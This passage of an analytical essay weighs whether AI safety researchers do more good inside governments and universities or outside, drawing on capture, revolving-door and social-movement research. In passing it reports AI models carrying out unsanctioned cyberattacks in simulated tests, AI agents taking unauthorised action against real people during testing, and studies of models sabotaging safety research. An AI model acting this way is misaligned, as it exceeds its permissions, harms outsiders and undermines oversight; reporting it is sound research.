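Professors with permanent posts can study almost anything, but younger researchers have to study what will get them hired. Korinek already had a record of work on financial crises when he changed subject. A doctoral student who wants to write about the end of human labour has no such record. Many economists also prefer studies based on data, and Korinek says AI's effects are not yet visible in the figures for growth, productivity or unemployment. The futures that safety researchers most want economists to examine are therefore among the riskiest subjects for a young economist to choose.

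Publication is also slow. Agrawal and colleagues published their book almost a year after the workshop, which is a long time in AI. Economists avoid this delay by releasing working papers, drafts that anyone can read before a journal accepts them. Korinek and Suh released theirs in March 2024, seven months before the Vienna lecture. The delay probably harms careers more than policy, because officials can read a working paper immediately, while hiring committees often wait to see which journal accepts it.

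Working in a university also doesn't guarantee contact with neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and who is responsible for them. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They analysed the network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

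Of the collaborations counted, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These three numbers are consistent only if the calculation leaves out people who had published in both fields, or assigns each of them to one field. Such people made up 51 per cent of the network, so the 83.1 per cent figure may overstate how separate the fields are. There is still a real divide, because the same figures imply that only about half of collaborations would have stayed within one field if researchers had ignored field when choosing co-authors.

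A small number of people connect safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between researchers in the two fields, and found that 58 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, or about 46 people, and 88.1 per cent through the top 5 per cent. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still accounted for 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few scientists have a great many co-authors, and the divide between the fields adds little to it.

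The study suggests that links between safety research and other fields are fragile, because a field that relies on a few dozen people for its outside contacts can lose many of those contacts when a few people leave for industry. It doesn't show that moving a safety researcher into another department would create lasting links, and it doesn't cover economics departments. Coauthorship also misses cases where people use each other's ideas without writing a paper together.

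### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats to its survival. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, a threat that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. Jason Matheny worked there before his career in the US government, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began there.

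The Future of Humanity Institute blames its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. According to its statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote in its final report that its last years suffered from "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", the Oxford Times reported.

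Oxford called the closure a difficult decision. It thanked the researchers for an important contribution and said that others at the university would probably continue working on the subject. It did not say why it had closed the institute.

Only one side has therefore given a detailed account, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He also admits that the institute's staff communicated differently from the rest of the university and made serious mistakes in dealing with it as a result. He suggests that the institute outgrew its place in the university and had to upset others to make room. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a widely criticised racist email he had written in the 1990s. The controversy may have influenced the final decision, but it cannot explain a freeze that began in 2020.

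The faculty may have had ordinary reasons for the freeze. An institute that grows on outside grants needs offices, supervision and administrative staff, and when a grant ends, the university may still have to employ the people it funded. A philosophy faculty might also wonder why it should be responsible for research on AI and biological risks. Without knowing Oxford's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the faculty was being careful or obstructive.

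There is no public evidence that Oxford objected to the institute's conclusions or stopped it from publishing a paper. Academic freedom protected what the researchers wrote, but not their jobs. Donors couldn't save the institute because the faculty did not allow it to raise money. Korinek is more secure at Virginia, where he is a professor in two schools and would keep his job if his AI programme closed. A donor who wants research on neglected futures to continue even if the researchers fall out with their faculty could pay for a permanent professorship instead of a centre staffed on short contracts, although the department would then choose the professor.

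## Do insiders keep their aims, or does the institution change them?

A slow change in one's own aims is harder to notice than the loss of a post, which happened to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Someone might join an agency to prevent loss of control of AI and, five years later, be running a competent programme on software security without having decided to drop the original aim. The pressure to change may come from AI companies, which supply the models, much of the information and often the best-paid next job; from political leaders, who can rewrite an office's mandate or replace its head; or from colleagues and habits inside the host institution, without anybody intending it.

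These pressures need different remedies. Barring staff from joining companies whose models they have tested would not protect an institute from a minister who dislikes the subject, and a law that did protect it would not help with staff who have come to see every problem as the companies do.

### Proving capture

People often call all of this capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that critics allege capture far more often than they prove it. In an 1892 letter, for example, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. This was a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways captured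 their regulator.

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic who alleges it has to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that somebody could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
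- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

A rule that happens to suit companies doesn't meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases as a result.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rules or replaced the agency. Suppose a testing institute softened a few sentences in each report to stay on good terms with a company. That might be weak capture, and a safety researcher who noticed it would still have a reason to stay.

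Defining the public interest is a serious obstacle to measuring drift in AI institutions. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An investigator could therefore compare the EU AI Office's conduct with the AI Act. The British institute and the American testing centre have no such statute, so an investigator would have to measure drift against ministers' announcements, which change when ministers are replaced.

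Activists, as well as industry, could capture an institution. Carpenter and Moss mention activists who value a good such as safety more highly than the public does, and critics of the Horizon fellowship suspected roughly this of the AI safety community. To prove capture, those critics would have to meet the same test. A list of fellows and their funders shows an opportunity to influence policy, but it is about as weak as Olney's letter as evidence of capture.

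### Colleagues and status

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American banking regulators repeatedly relaxed rules in ways that banks wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, doubts that bribes or the hope of a better job can fully explain this. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that what suited the banks was good for the country. Kwak calls the process behind such beliefs cultural capture, and describes three ways it can work. Regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and are more open to views they hear from people in their social circle.

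One incident in Kwak's account shows the group effect. In 2010, staff from a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large financial company. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that regulated the company and kept its own staff on site.

Status can influence decisions even when it is irrelevant to them. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

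AI testers seem exposed to all three effects. Many of them used to work at the companies whose models they examine, and they share training, friends and vocabulary with the safety teams there. But a tester who identifies with a company's safety team may have little sympathy for its sales department, and friends on that team could warn the tester about problems as well as make excuses for them. Nobody has measured which they do more often.

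Cultural capture would be hard to measure, because a belief that suits the industry may also be reasonable, and an official usually has several reasons for holding it. Kwak concedes this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. The concept is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to diagnose a particular agency.

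The culture of the host institution can also protect a researcher's aims. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had never before worked anywhere so uniformly full of people who took AI seriously and wanted to improve the world. A researcher with such colleagues has little reason to abandon a concern about catastrophe, though they may also hear few objections to it. A lone safety researcher in a treasury would hear more objections and have more reason to give up the concern.

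### A seat at the table

An institution can also deal with critics by inviting them in. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The agency built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. It feared local opposition, so it worked through the region's agricultural colleges and farm organisations.

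Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible positions and some of the work but keeps the decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it gives powerful outsiders real influence over decisions, often without admitting it. The Authority's farming partners gained this influence, and the Authority came to defend their interests even against some of its own plans for public land around the reservoirs.

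Embedded researchers hope to influence decisions but could easily end up with only a formal role. An agency might put a well-known safety researcher on its AI committee, name them in its annual report and send the committee each policy after the minister has approved it. The researcher would have the same title either way, so a better sign of influence is whether anyone delays or changes a decision because the researcher has not yet agreed to it.

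James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes what happened to the officials who doubted the war. Many stayed in government, and their colleagues treated them kindly. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate. His colleagues regularly asked him to argue against escalation, listened, and then escalated anyway. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had given him a hearing. Thomson admits that he too enjoyed being introduced as his employer's "favorite dove".

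Doubters also silenced themselves, through what Thomson calls the "effectiveness" trap. Officials' influence depended on a reputation for being effective, and those who objected too often would lose that reputation. So they gave way on one decision to keep their influence over a later one. Each concession could be sensible, but the same reasoning applied to the next decision too. Resignation looked worse still, because it meant giving up even a small chance of preventing something bad.

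AI safety researchers may be more prone than other insiders to protect their influence by staying quiet, because many of them expect the most important decisions to come later, when models are more capable. A researcher who believes this can justify not objecting to almost any present decision, since a quarrel now might exclude them from the later ones. One defence is to decide in advance which decisions would be worth losing influence over, and to tell someone outside the institution.

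Thomson also saw doubters end up in public relations. A White House colleague who had worked on Indochina since 1954 spent three quarters of his time drafting replies to critics and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics, because superiors thought a doubter could best soothe other doubters. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. If the AI safety community were criticising a government, that government might well give its embedded researchers similar work.

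As the war became more sensitive, senior generalists took over and shut the specialists out. Something similar seems to have happened in June 2026, when the American testing centre had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic's models.

Thomson's essay is one man's account, written after he had left government and when the war was going badly. It can't show what would have happened if Ball had resigned in public, and Thomson concedes that matters might have got worse faster without Ball's objections. The essay is therefore good evidence that an institution can tolerate dissent without acting on it, but much weaker evidence that the dissenters should have left.

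### Patent examiners and their future employers

The influence of a possible job in industry is easier to study than that of friendship or status, because researchers can follow people from one employer to the next. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant patents. Their data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners later joined law firms that file applications, according to Boult, a firm of patent attorneys.

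Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. That alone does not prove favouritism. An examiner might have approved many of a firm's applications because they were carefully prepared, then joined the firm for the same reason.

Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that never hired the examiner. An examiner who hopes to live in a particular city has a reason to please every firm there, including those that will not offer a job. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that examiners extended much of the same leniency to other firms near their eventual employer. Admiration for one firm's work would not explain leniency toward its neighbors. The effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions.

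The leniency seems to have lowered standards. The affected patents made broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, a common sign of lower quality. This evidence is about as close as a revolving-door study has come to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, though it is stronger for examiners courting firms than for firms setting out to corrupt examiners.

### Lawyers who became tougher

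The hope of a better job can also make an official stricter. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The New York Times reported that about a third of them left for private law firms.

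deHaan and colleagues set out two possibilities. A lawyer might go easy on defendants to please the firms that represent them. Or the lawyer might fight hard, because a firm that defends clients against the SEC wants to hire someone who has shown skill in such cases. The results mostly fitted the second explanation, although there was some evidence of favours too. In a 2012 draft, lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in two ways that are easy to count, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). They more often referred cases to the Justice Department, which can bring criminal charges, and more often named chief executives as defendants.

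The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a favour that took the form of never opening a case. It also infers a lawyer's incentives from the job the lawyer eventually took. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, comments specifically on how it measures those incentives. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

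The two results are compatible if officials try to impress future employers with whatever those employers value. A law firm that files patents gains from a lenient examiner, while one that defends companies in court gains from hiring a formidable opponent. Visibility probably matters too, since other lawyers can watch a trial but few people will reread a routine patent decision.

### What carries over to AI testing

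AI companies hire testers to find flaws in their models, so someone at a government institute who breaks a company's safeguards shows the company that they can do that job. For these testers, the SEC result seems the better guide. It seems a poorer guide for policy staff, because a company recruiting for its government-relations team may prefer an official who has been reasonable about deadlines and definitions. Staff who decide how serious a flaw is, or whether to publish it, also have similar quiet discretion to the patent examiners.

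Testers also have few possible employers. A patent examiner can choose among many law firms, but a tester who offended two frontier AI companies would lose access to much of the private market for their skills.

Neither study covers an agency that depends on companies for access. Inventors need the patent office's approval, and the SEC can sue a company without its consent. But the British institute needs companies' consent, so even staff who never intend to leave have a reason to keep the companies happy. The institute also has research partnerships with companies whose models it may have to criticise. It deepened one with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026.

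The institute (AISI) has nonetheless published results that no company would want. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This counts against crude capture but can't rule out a subtler form, because outsiders can't see which findings the institute withheld or softened.

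An investigator could adapt Tabakovic and Wollmann's method to settle some of this, comparing reports from testers who later joined a company with reports on the same models from colleagues who stayed. But their patent study had around 1,000 leavers, and the British institute has little more than 100 technical staff, so for years there will be too few departures to tell favouritism from chance.

### Working for leaders who disagree

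Political leaders usually have no jobs for safety researchers, but they decide what an agency is for. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) examines how officials perform under a president of the other party, using US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 matched with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with each president but career civil servants did not, so at any time many civil servants were working for leaders whose party they opposed.

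Spenkuch and colleagues measured the effect on performance by studying procurement officers, who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer before and after the presidency changed party, so fixed differences between officers, such as how careful they are, don't affect the result. Under a president of the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were higher by about 8 per cent of the average overrun. If a typical contract ran $100,000 over budget, a politically opposed officer's would run about $108,000 over.

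The pattern was consistent with a loss of morale, in which officials put less effort into a mission they no longer share. It suggests that insiders may keep their beliefs under hostile leaders but work less. A safety researcher in this position might, for example, stop working late to look for flaws that nobody had asked about.

An 8 per cent effect is fairly small, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to stay through a change of government, as Paul Christiano did at the American centre. However, procurement officers do much the same job under every president, whereas the Trump administration changed the centre's mandate and paused its public reports, a larger disruption than having a boss from the other party. Party registration is also a crude measure of commitment to AI safety, a cause with supporters in both parties.

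### Industry influence on AI policy

Direct evidence about AI is thinner, and most of it concerns how companies try to influence officials, not what officials then do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The channel of influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss and how they frame it), which came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and selective release of information in 9.

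Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and none suggested that regulators saw themselves as part of the AI industry, as Kwak thinks bank regulators did with banking. Seven did worry about the influence of status, for example when politicians wanted to be close to a fashionable chief executive. At the time, the United States had no regulation of general-purpose AI to enforce, so there was little for companies to capture.

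Two remarks by a former congressional staff member raise doubts about the strategy of embedding researchers. The first was that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else and can win those arguments. The second was that when congressional offices hire more technical experts, they sometimes become less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Experts may simply talk politicians out of bad ideas. But a technically minded safety researcher may also help shift the discussion to technical details, where companies have the advantage and citizens' groups have little to say.

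The same person observed that companies can support people who already agree with them, which is easier than paying people to change their minds. An insider could then keep every original aim and still be useful to a company. For example, a large developer that favours licensing out of self-interest can help a researcher who sincerely wants it get a hearing, without needing to corrupt the researcher.

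*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, raises a similar concern. It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few people have described the problem in detail. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly feared the opposite, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. The article gives a reason for caution about safety rules that large companies welcome, but its abstract argues about what could go wrong and does not count cases.

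*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Ten were high-profile revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

These numbers reflect news coverage more than government. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. They took 25 of their 100 articles from a collection that researchers had put together on the subject, and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Revolving-door cases appeared in 24 per cent of the hand-picked articles but only 5 per cent of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion.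 They also count a company's complaint about unfair rules as a mechanism of capture, though under Carpenter and Moss's test it would be at most a possible first step.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The clearest change of direction at an institute with many safety researchers came from politicians. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work would not change.

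The two statements can't both be entirely true, because a year earlier the institute had reported that AI models could produce biased results. The two excluded subjects were those that most annoyed American Republicans. Three days before Kyle's speech, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. It is a fair guess that ministers wanted to please Washington. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. But nobody has shown that any company asked for the change, so the change does not meet the test for capture.

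AISI's blog gives a rough way to check a separate question, whether the institute's agenda has been diluted. It lists 25 posts up to 10 February 2025 and 72 from then until late October 2026. The table assigns each post to a single subject based on its title and summary.

| Main subject of post | Before the change (25 posts) | After the change (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, misalignment and oversight of AI | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
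| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse material | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 7 (10%) |
| Other, mainly testing methods, safeguards and news | 22 (88%) | 36 (50%) |

The institute published far more about loss of control under its new name than under the old one. The later posts cover tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, ways to monitor AI agents that might be working against their users, and grants for 60 alignment projects. One describes AI agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations during the institute's own testing.

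The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI models persuade people, and how AI affects productivity at work. No title in either period mentions bias or free speech.

These counts are crude. Some early posts were general progress reports that covered several subjects, so the first column understates the early work on cyberattacks and other dangers. The counts also cover blog posts rather than research papers, and some posts would fit under two headings. The growth in work on loss of control may not have come from the change of name. The institute had hired more people, AI agents had become capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, and some of the research that appeared in spring 2025 must have begun before Kyle's speech. But the counts do show that the new name did not stop the institute from working on loss of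 control.

Whether this counts as dilution depends on whose aims one started with. Someone worried about AI systems that treat job applicants unfairly would say the government abandoned a harm that is already happening because it was politically convenient. The surviving work on voters and persuasion does not address that harm, since it concerns what AI leads people to believe, not how AI treats them. On this reading, the safety researchers kept their own subject partly because ministers gave up somebody else's, and if the safety community stays silent in such cases, it will find fewer allies when ministers lose interest in loss of control.

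The other reading is that a narrower remit protected the work. Defence ministries and conservative politicians are comfortable with the word "security", and a government that has accepted it can fund research on disobedient AI agents without seeming to take a side in an argument about censorship. The American centre offers some support for this reading. Its new mandate also stressed security but left out loss of control, and it has published much less on that subject. This suggests that the word alone was not enough, and that it mattered who was using it. In Britain, researchers who cared about loss of control were already running large parts of the institute when the name changed.

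For people who joined to prevent a catastrophe, the second reading fits the evidence better, though the change still caused them some difficulty. Irving writes that the room for useful action in government seemed to shrink after he joined but has recently "expanded enormously". Someone who judged the institute in spring 2025, soon after its name changed, could reasonably have concluded that it was time to leave.

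## When is a placement better than independent research or advocacy?

Officials give up several freedoms that they regain when they leave government. An official who thinks a policy is reckless can argue against it in meetings but usually can't do so in a newspaper. A researcher who joins a treasury to study a collapse in wages may instead have to spend a year on the next tax forecast because the minister wants it. Officials also need approval to publish, which in defence work may never come. A slow security clearance and a few months of learning procedures can use up half of a twelve-month fellowship.

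Some posts are less restrictive. The British institute publishes much of its research, and Irving, who is now starting a non-profit, chose much of his own work there.

Since leaving the American testing centre, Paul Christiano has spoken more freely than a serving official could. In September he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. An official at a centre whose mandate doesn't mention loss of control would have struggled to get either statement approved. Christiano is not a complete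 outsider, however, because he serves on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. The interview introduces him as speaking "as a private citizen", which separates his views from the board's.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). A complaint has more force when the person making it could plausibly leave. But if the most demanding people leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who care most about quality may move their children elsewhere, and the school then receives fewer complaints.

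Unlike a driver who sells a bad car, someone who leaves a government agency still has to live with its decisions. A researcher who resigns from a defence ministry, for example, can still die in a war it starts. Officials therefore have a reason to stay however bad things get, which helps explain the silence Thomson saw among those who doubted the Vietnam War. Hirschman thought people in this position should sometimes resign and fight the policy from outside.

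A safety researcher's threat to resign carries weight only if the host would struggle to replace them or would find their departure embarrassing. A fellow with two months left has little leverage. A well-known researcher might achieve more by resigning publicly than by writing memos for a year, provided they can explain why they left. Someone who knows of the danger only from classified work can't do that, so candidates have reason to ask before accepting a post what they could say publicly if they left.

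### The case for more advocates

People who stay outside these institutions can speak publicly from the start, but they have to choose between producing research and persuading people to act on it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, estimates that US AI policy has about 3.6 researchers per advocate and argues that extra effort would now do more good in advocacy. The estimate comes from a count of about 200 researchers and 56 advocates, sorted mainly by job title. The count left out government employees, so researchers placed in government are in neither group.

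The essay's author thinks another good idea for a safety measure would probably be neglected, because companies already neglect many that researchers have recommended for years, including some cheap ones. The author also thinks that governments don't enforce these measures because few officials believe in the danger, and that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about it. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". In 2023, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior-level meetings on AI were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

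One meeting rarely changes someone's mind. The essay cites research on ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, which found that they shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials may therefore need to hear the same warning many times from different people, but funders tend to see a second organisation giving that warning as redundant.

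The author admits to having a stake, since CeSIA does this kind of work. The ratio is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows what the right ratio would be, and a researcher who briefs officials every week still counts as a researcher. Advocates can also get a bad law passed. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed registration or approval rules could protect large companies from competition without making AI safe. It calls for research aimed at current proposals and closer work between researchers and policymakers.

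A placement takes people away from advocacy, because civil servants can't campaign. But the officials the essay aims to reach include ministers' advisers and the staff who enforce laws. An embedded researcher may hold one of those jobs, or share an office with someone who does and raise the subject twenty times a year, while a visiting advocate might get half an hour.

Outsiders don't always use their freedom to speak. According to the essay, almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely in private obscure the subject in public. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it, but had removed the page on risks from its own website to look more institutional, a decision the author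 now regrets.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* separates formal powers, such as control over chip exports, from informal ones, such as research and agenda-setting, and says the informal powers can matter as much or more. An agency without formal powers has to persuade others to act, much as a think tank does. A researcher who joins one gives up public speech and gains no authority in return, so the job has to offer something else, such as early access to models or a seat in meetings that outsiders can't attend.

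### A rough comparison

A simple formula can help someone compare a placement with work outside:

value of a placement = p × s × d × r

- p is the probability of the harmful future
- s is the share of its harm that good action by the host institution would prevent
- d is the change in the chance of that action because this person, and not the next candidate, holds the post
- r is the fraction of the term in which the person keeps the post, their aims and their discretion

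Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation has a 30% chance of causing a fiscal crisis, that good action by the treasury would prevent 20% of the harm, and that hiring this researcher raises the chance of that action by one percentage point.

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.01 × r = 0.0006 × r

If the same person's research outside government would be worth 0.0005 on this scale, the placement wins only if

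r > 0.0005 ÷ 0.0006 ≈ 0.83

A two-year placement is better than outside research only if the researcher has the job, their original aims and the discretion to make decisions for more than 20 of the 24 months. If nobody trusts a newcomer with a decision for the first six months, the researcher can meet all three conditions for at most 18 months. Outside research is then the better choice, even if the researcher keeps the job and the same aims throughout.

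The result changes a great deal with d.

| Change in the chance of good action (d) | Value if r = 1 | r needed to match outside research | Months needed out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0003 | Impossible | None would be enough |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.17 | 4 |

d is also the hardest number to estimate, because it is a small difference between two uncertain probabilities. A d of 0.01 might mean a 31 per cent chance that the treasury acts if it hires this researcher and a 30 per cent chance if it hires the runner-up. Nobody can forecast a treasury that precisely. If the first figure were 32 per cent, ten months of influence would be enough, and if it were 30 per cent, the placement would be worth nothing. An applicant can ask the host who else is likely to get the job. If the post would otherwise go unfilled, or go to someone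 who has never used a frontier model, a placement can beat outside research even for a person who expects to be sidelined within six months.

The value of the outside work is also a guess. Someone who accepts the argument for advocacy might value a year or two of it at 0.0010. A placement with a d of 0.01 could then never be better than the outside work, and one with a d of 0.02 would again be better only if r were above 0.83.

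The formula leaves out what a person learns from the placement. Someone who spends two years in a ministry learns how it makes decisions and which arguments fail there, and can use that knowledge for decades, as Jason Matheny presumably did. For someone early in their career, this could be worth more than anything they achieve in the first post. A senior researcher has fewer years left to use the knowledge and usually gives up more valuable work to get it.

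The formula also assumes that a placement can at worst achieve nothing, when it could do harm. The runner-up might have been better, which would make d negative. A researcher's approval might let a dangerous military system through, as described earlier. Someone who loses their original aims may also start to defend the host's policies with a safety expert's authority. If they did as much harm in the second half of the term as good in the first, the total would be zero, but the formula would credit them with half the full value.

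A placement could help or harm through its effect on colleagues. A good researcher may hire others or get a whole team interested in frontier models, while a clumsy one may make the agency reluctant to hire from the safety field again.

Another problem is that the formula treats every month alike. Someone who loses their post in the last month of a two-year term, a week before the decision that mattered, has an r of 0.96 but no effect. And r may be lowest in the futures that matter most, because a government rushing to win an AI race is more likely both to cause a catastrophe and to remove people who object.

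### Insiders in other movements

A movement can combine inside and outside work. *Social-Movement Insiders* (Santoro and McGuire, 1997) studies "institutional activists", movement members who hold government posts and pursue the movement's goals through ordinary bureaucratic channels. It uses regression analysis to examine which factors were associated with more comprehensive affirmative action and comparable worth policies in US states. The civil rights movement wanted affirmative action, and the women's movement wanted comparable worth, which means equal pay for different jobs of equal value.

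Movement organisations outside government were decisive only for affirmative action, while insiders were important only for comparable worth, so the result doesn't show that insiders do better when they have outside allies. Comparable worth may have suited insiders because it depends on technical comparisons of jobs and pay scales, which officials handle. If that is the reason, a testing standard for AI models seems better suited to insiders, and a law to slow AI development to a public campaign.

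*The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (Banaszak, 2010) provides better evidence that the two groups help each other. It draws on archives and interviews with forty feminists who had held senior posts in the US federal government. In December 1967 the National Organization for Women picketed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for allowing separate job advertisements for men and women. Many of the protest's planners were federal employees, including staff from the Navy and the CIA. Some helped to organise it but stayed away because they feared their supervisors.

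In her 2010 review of the book, Jo Freeman describes how insiders and outsiders divided the work. Outsiders made the demand for change visible, and insiders then used their positions to write the laws and regulations. Insiders also found promising discrimination cases, referred the plaintiffs and wrote legal briefs, though they could not appear in court as the lawyers. They passed information to women outside government, who could bring in the press and voters. Insiders even arranged protests against their own agencies when they thought it necessary.

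Entering government didn't necessarily make these women moderate. According to *The unobtrusive action of femocrats* (Bereni, 2011), a third of them described themselves as seeking radical change. When the Reagan administration turned against their cause, some set aside the most closely watched issues and kept working on others. However, Banaszak found interviewees partly by asking earlier ones for names, and women who had given up the cause soon after taking office were unlikely to be named. The book also has no comparison group of insiders without outside allies. Freeman was a sympathetic reader, since she had argued for working both inside and outside in an earlier book of her own.

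Bereni objects that Banaszak concentrates on individuals and neglects the government offices for women's policy, which can sustain a cause when the movement outside government is weak. About two-thirds of Banaszak's interviewees had worked in one of these offices. AI safety institutes may support safety researchers in the same way. If so, a lone researcher at a banking supervisor would have a harder time than most of those interviewees did.

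AI safety researchers could copy only some of these methods. Much of what a model tester knows is classified or confidential to a company, and passing it to campaigners could end the testing programme or break the law. A tester can properly tell outside groups that a public consultation has opened and what kind of evidence the agency lacks. Secretly coordinating with campaigners would also confirm what critics suspect about donor-funded fellows. The women's movement had millions of supporters who could pressure politicians, whereas an AI safety insider who spots an opportunity has perhaps a few dozen advocates to tell. More advocacy would therefore make placements more useful.

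### What safeguards can protect

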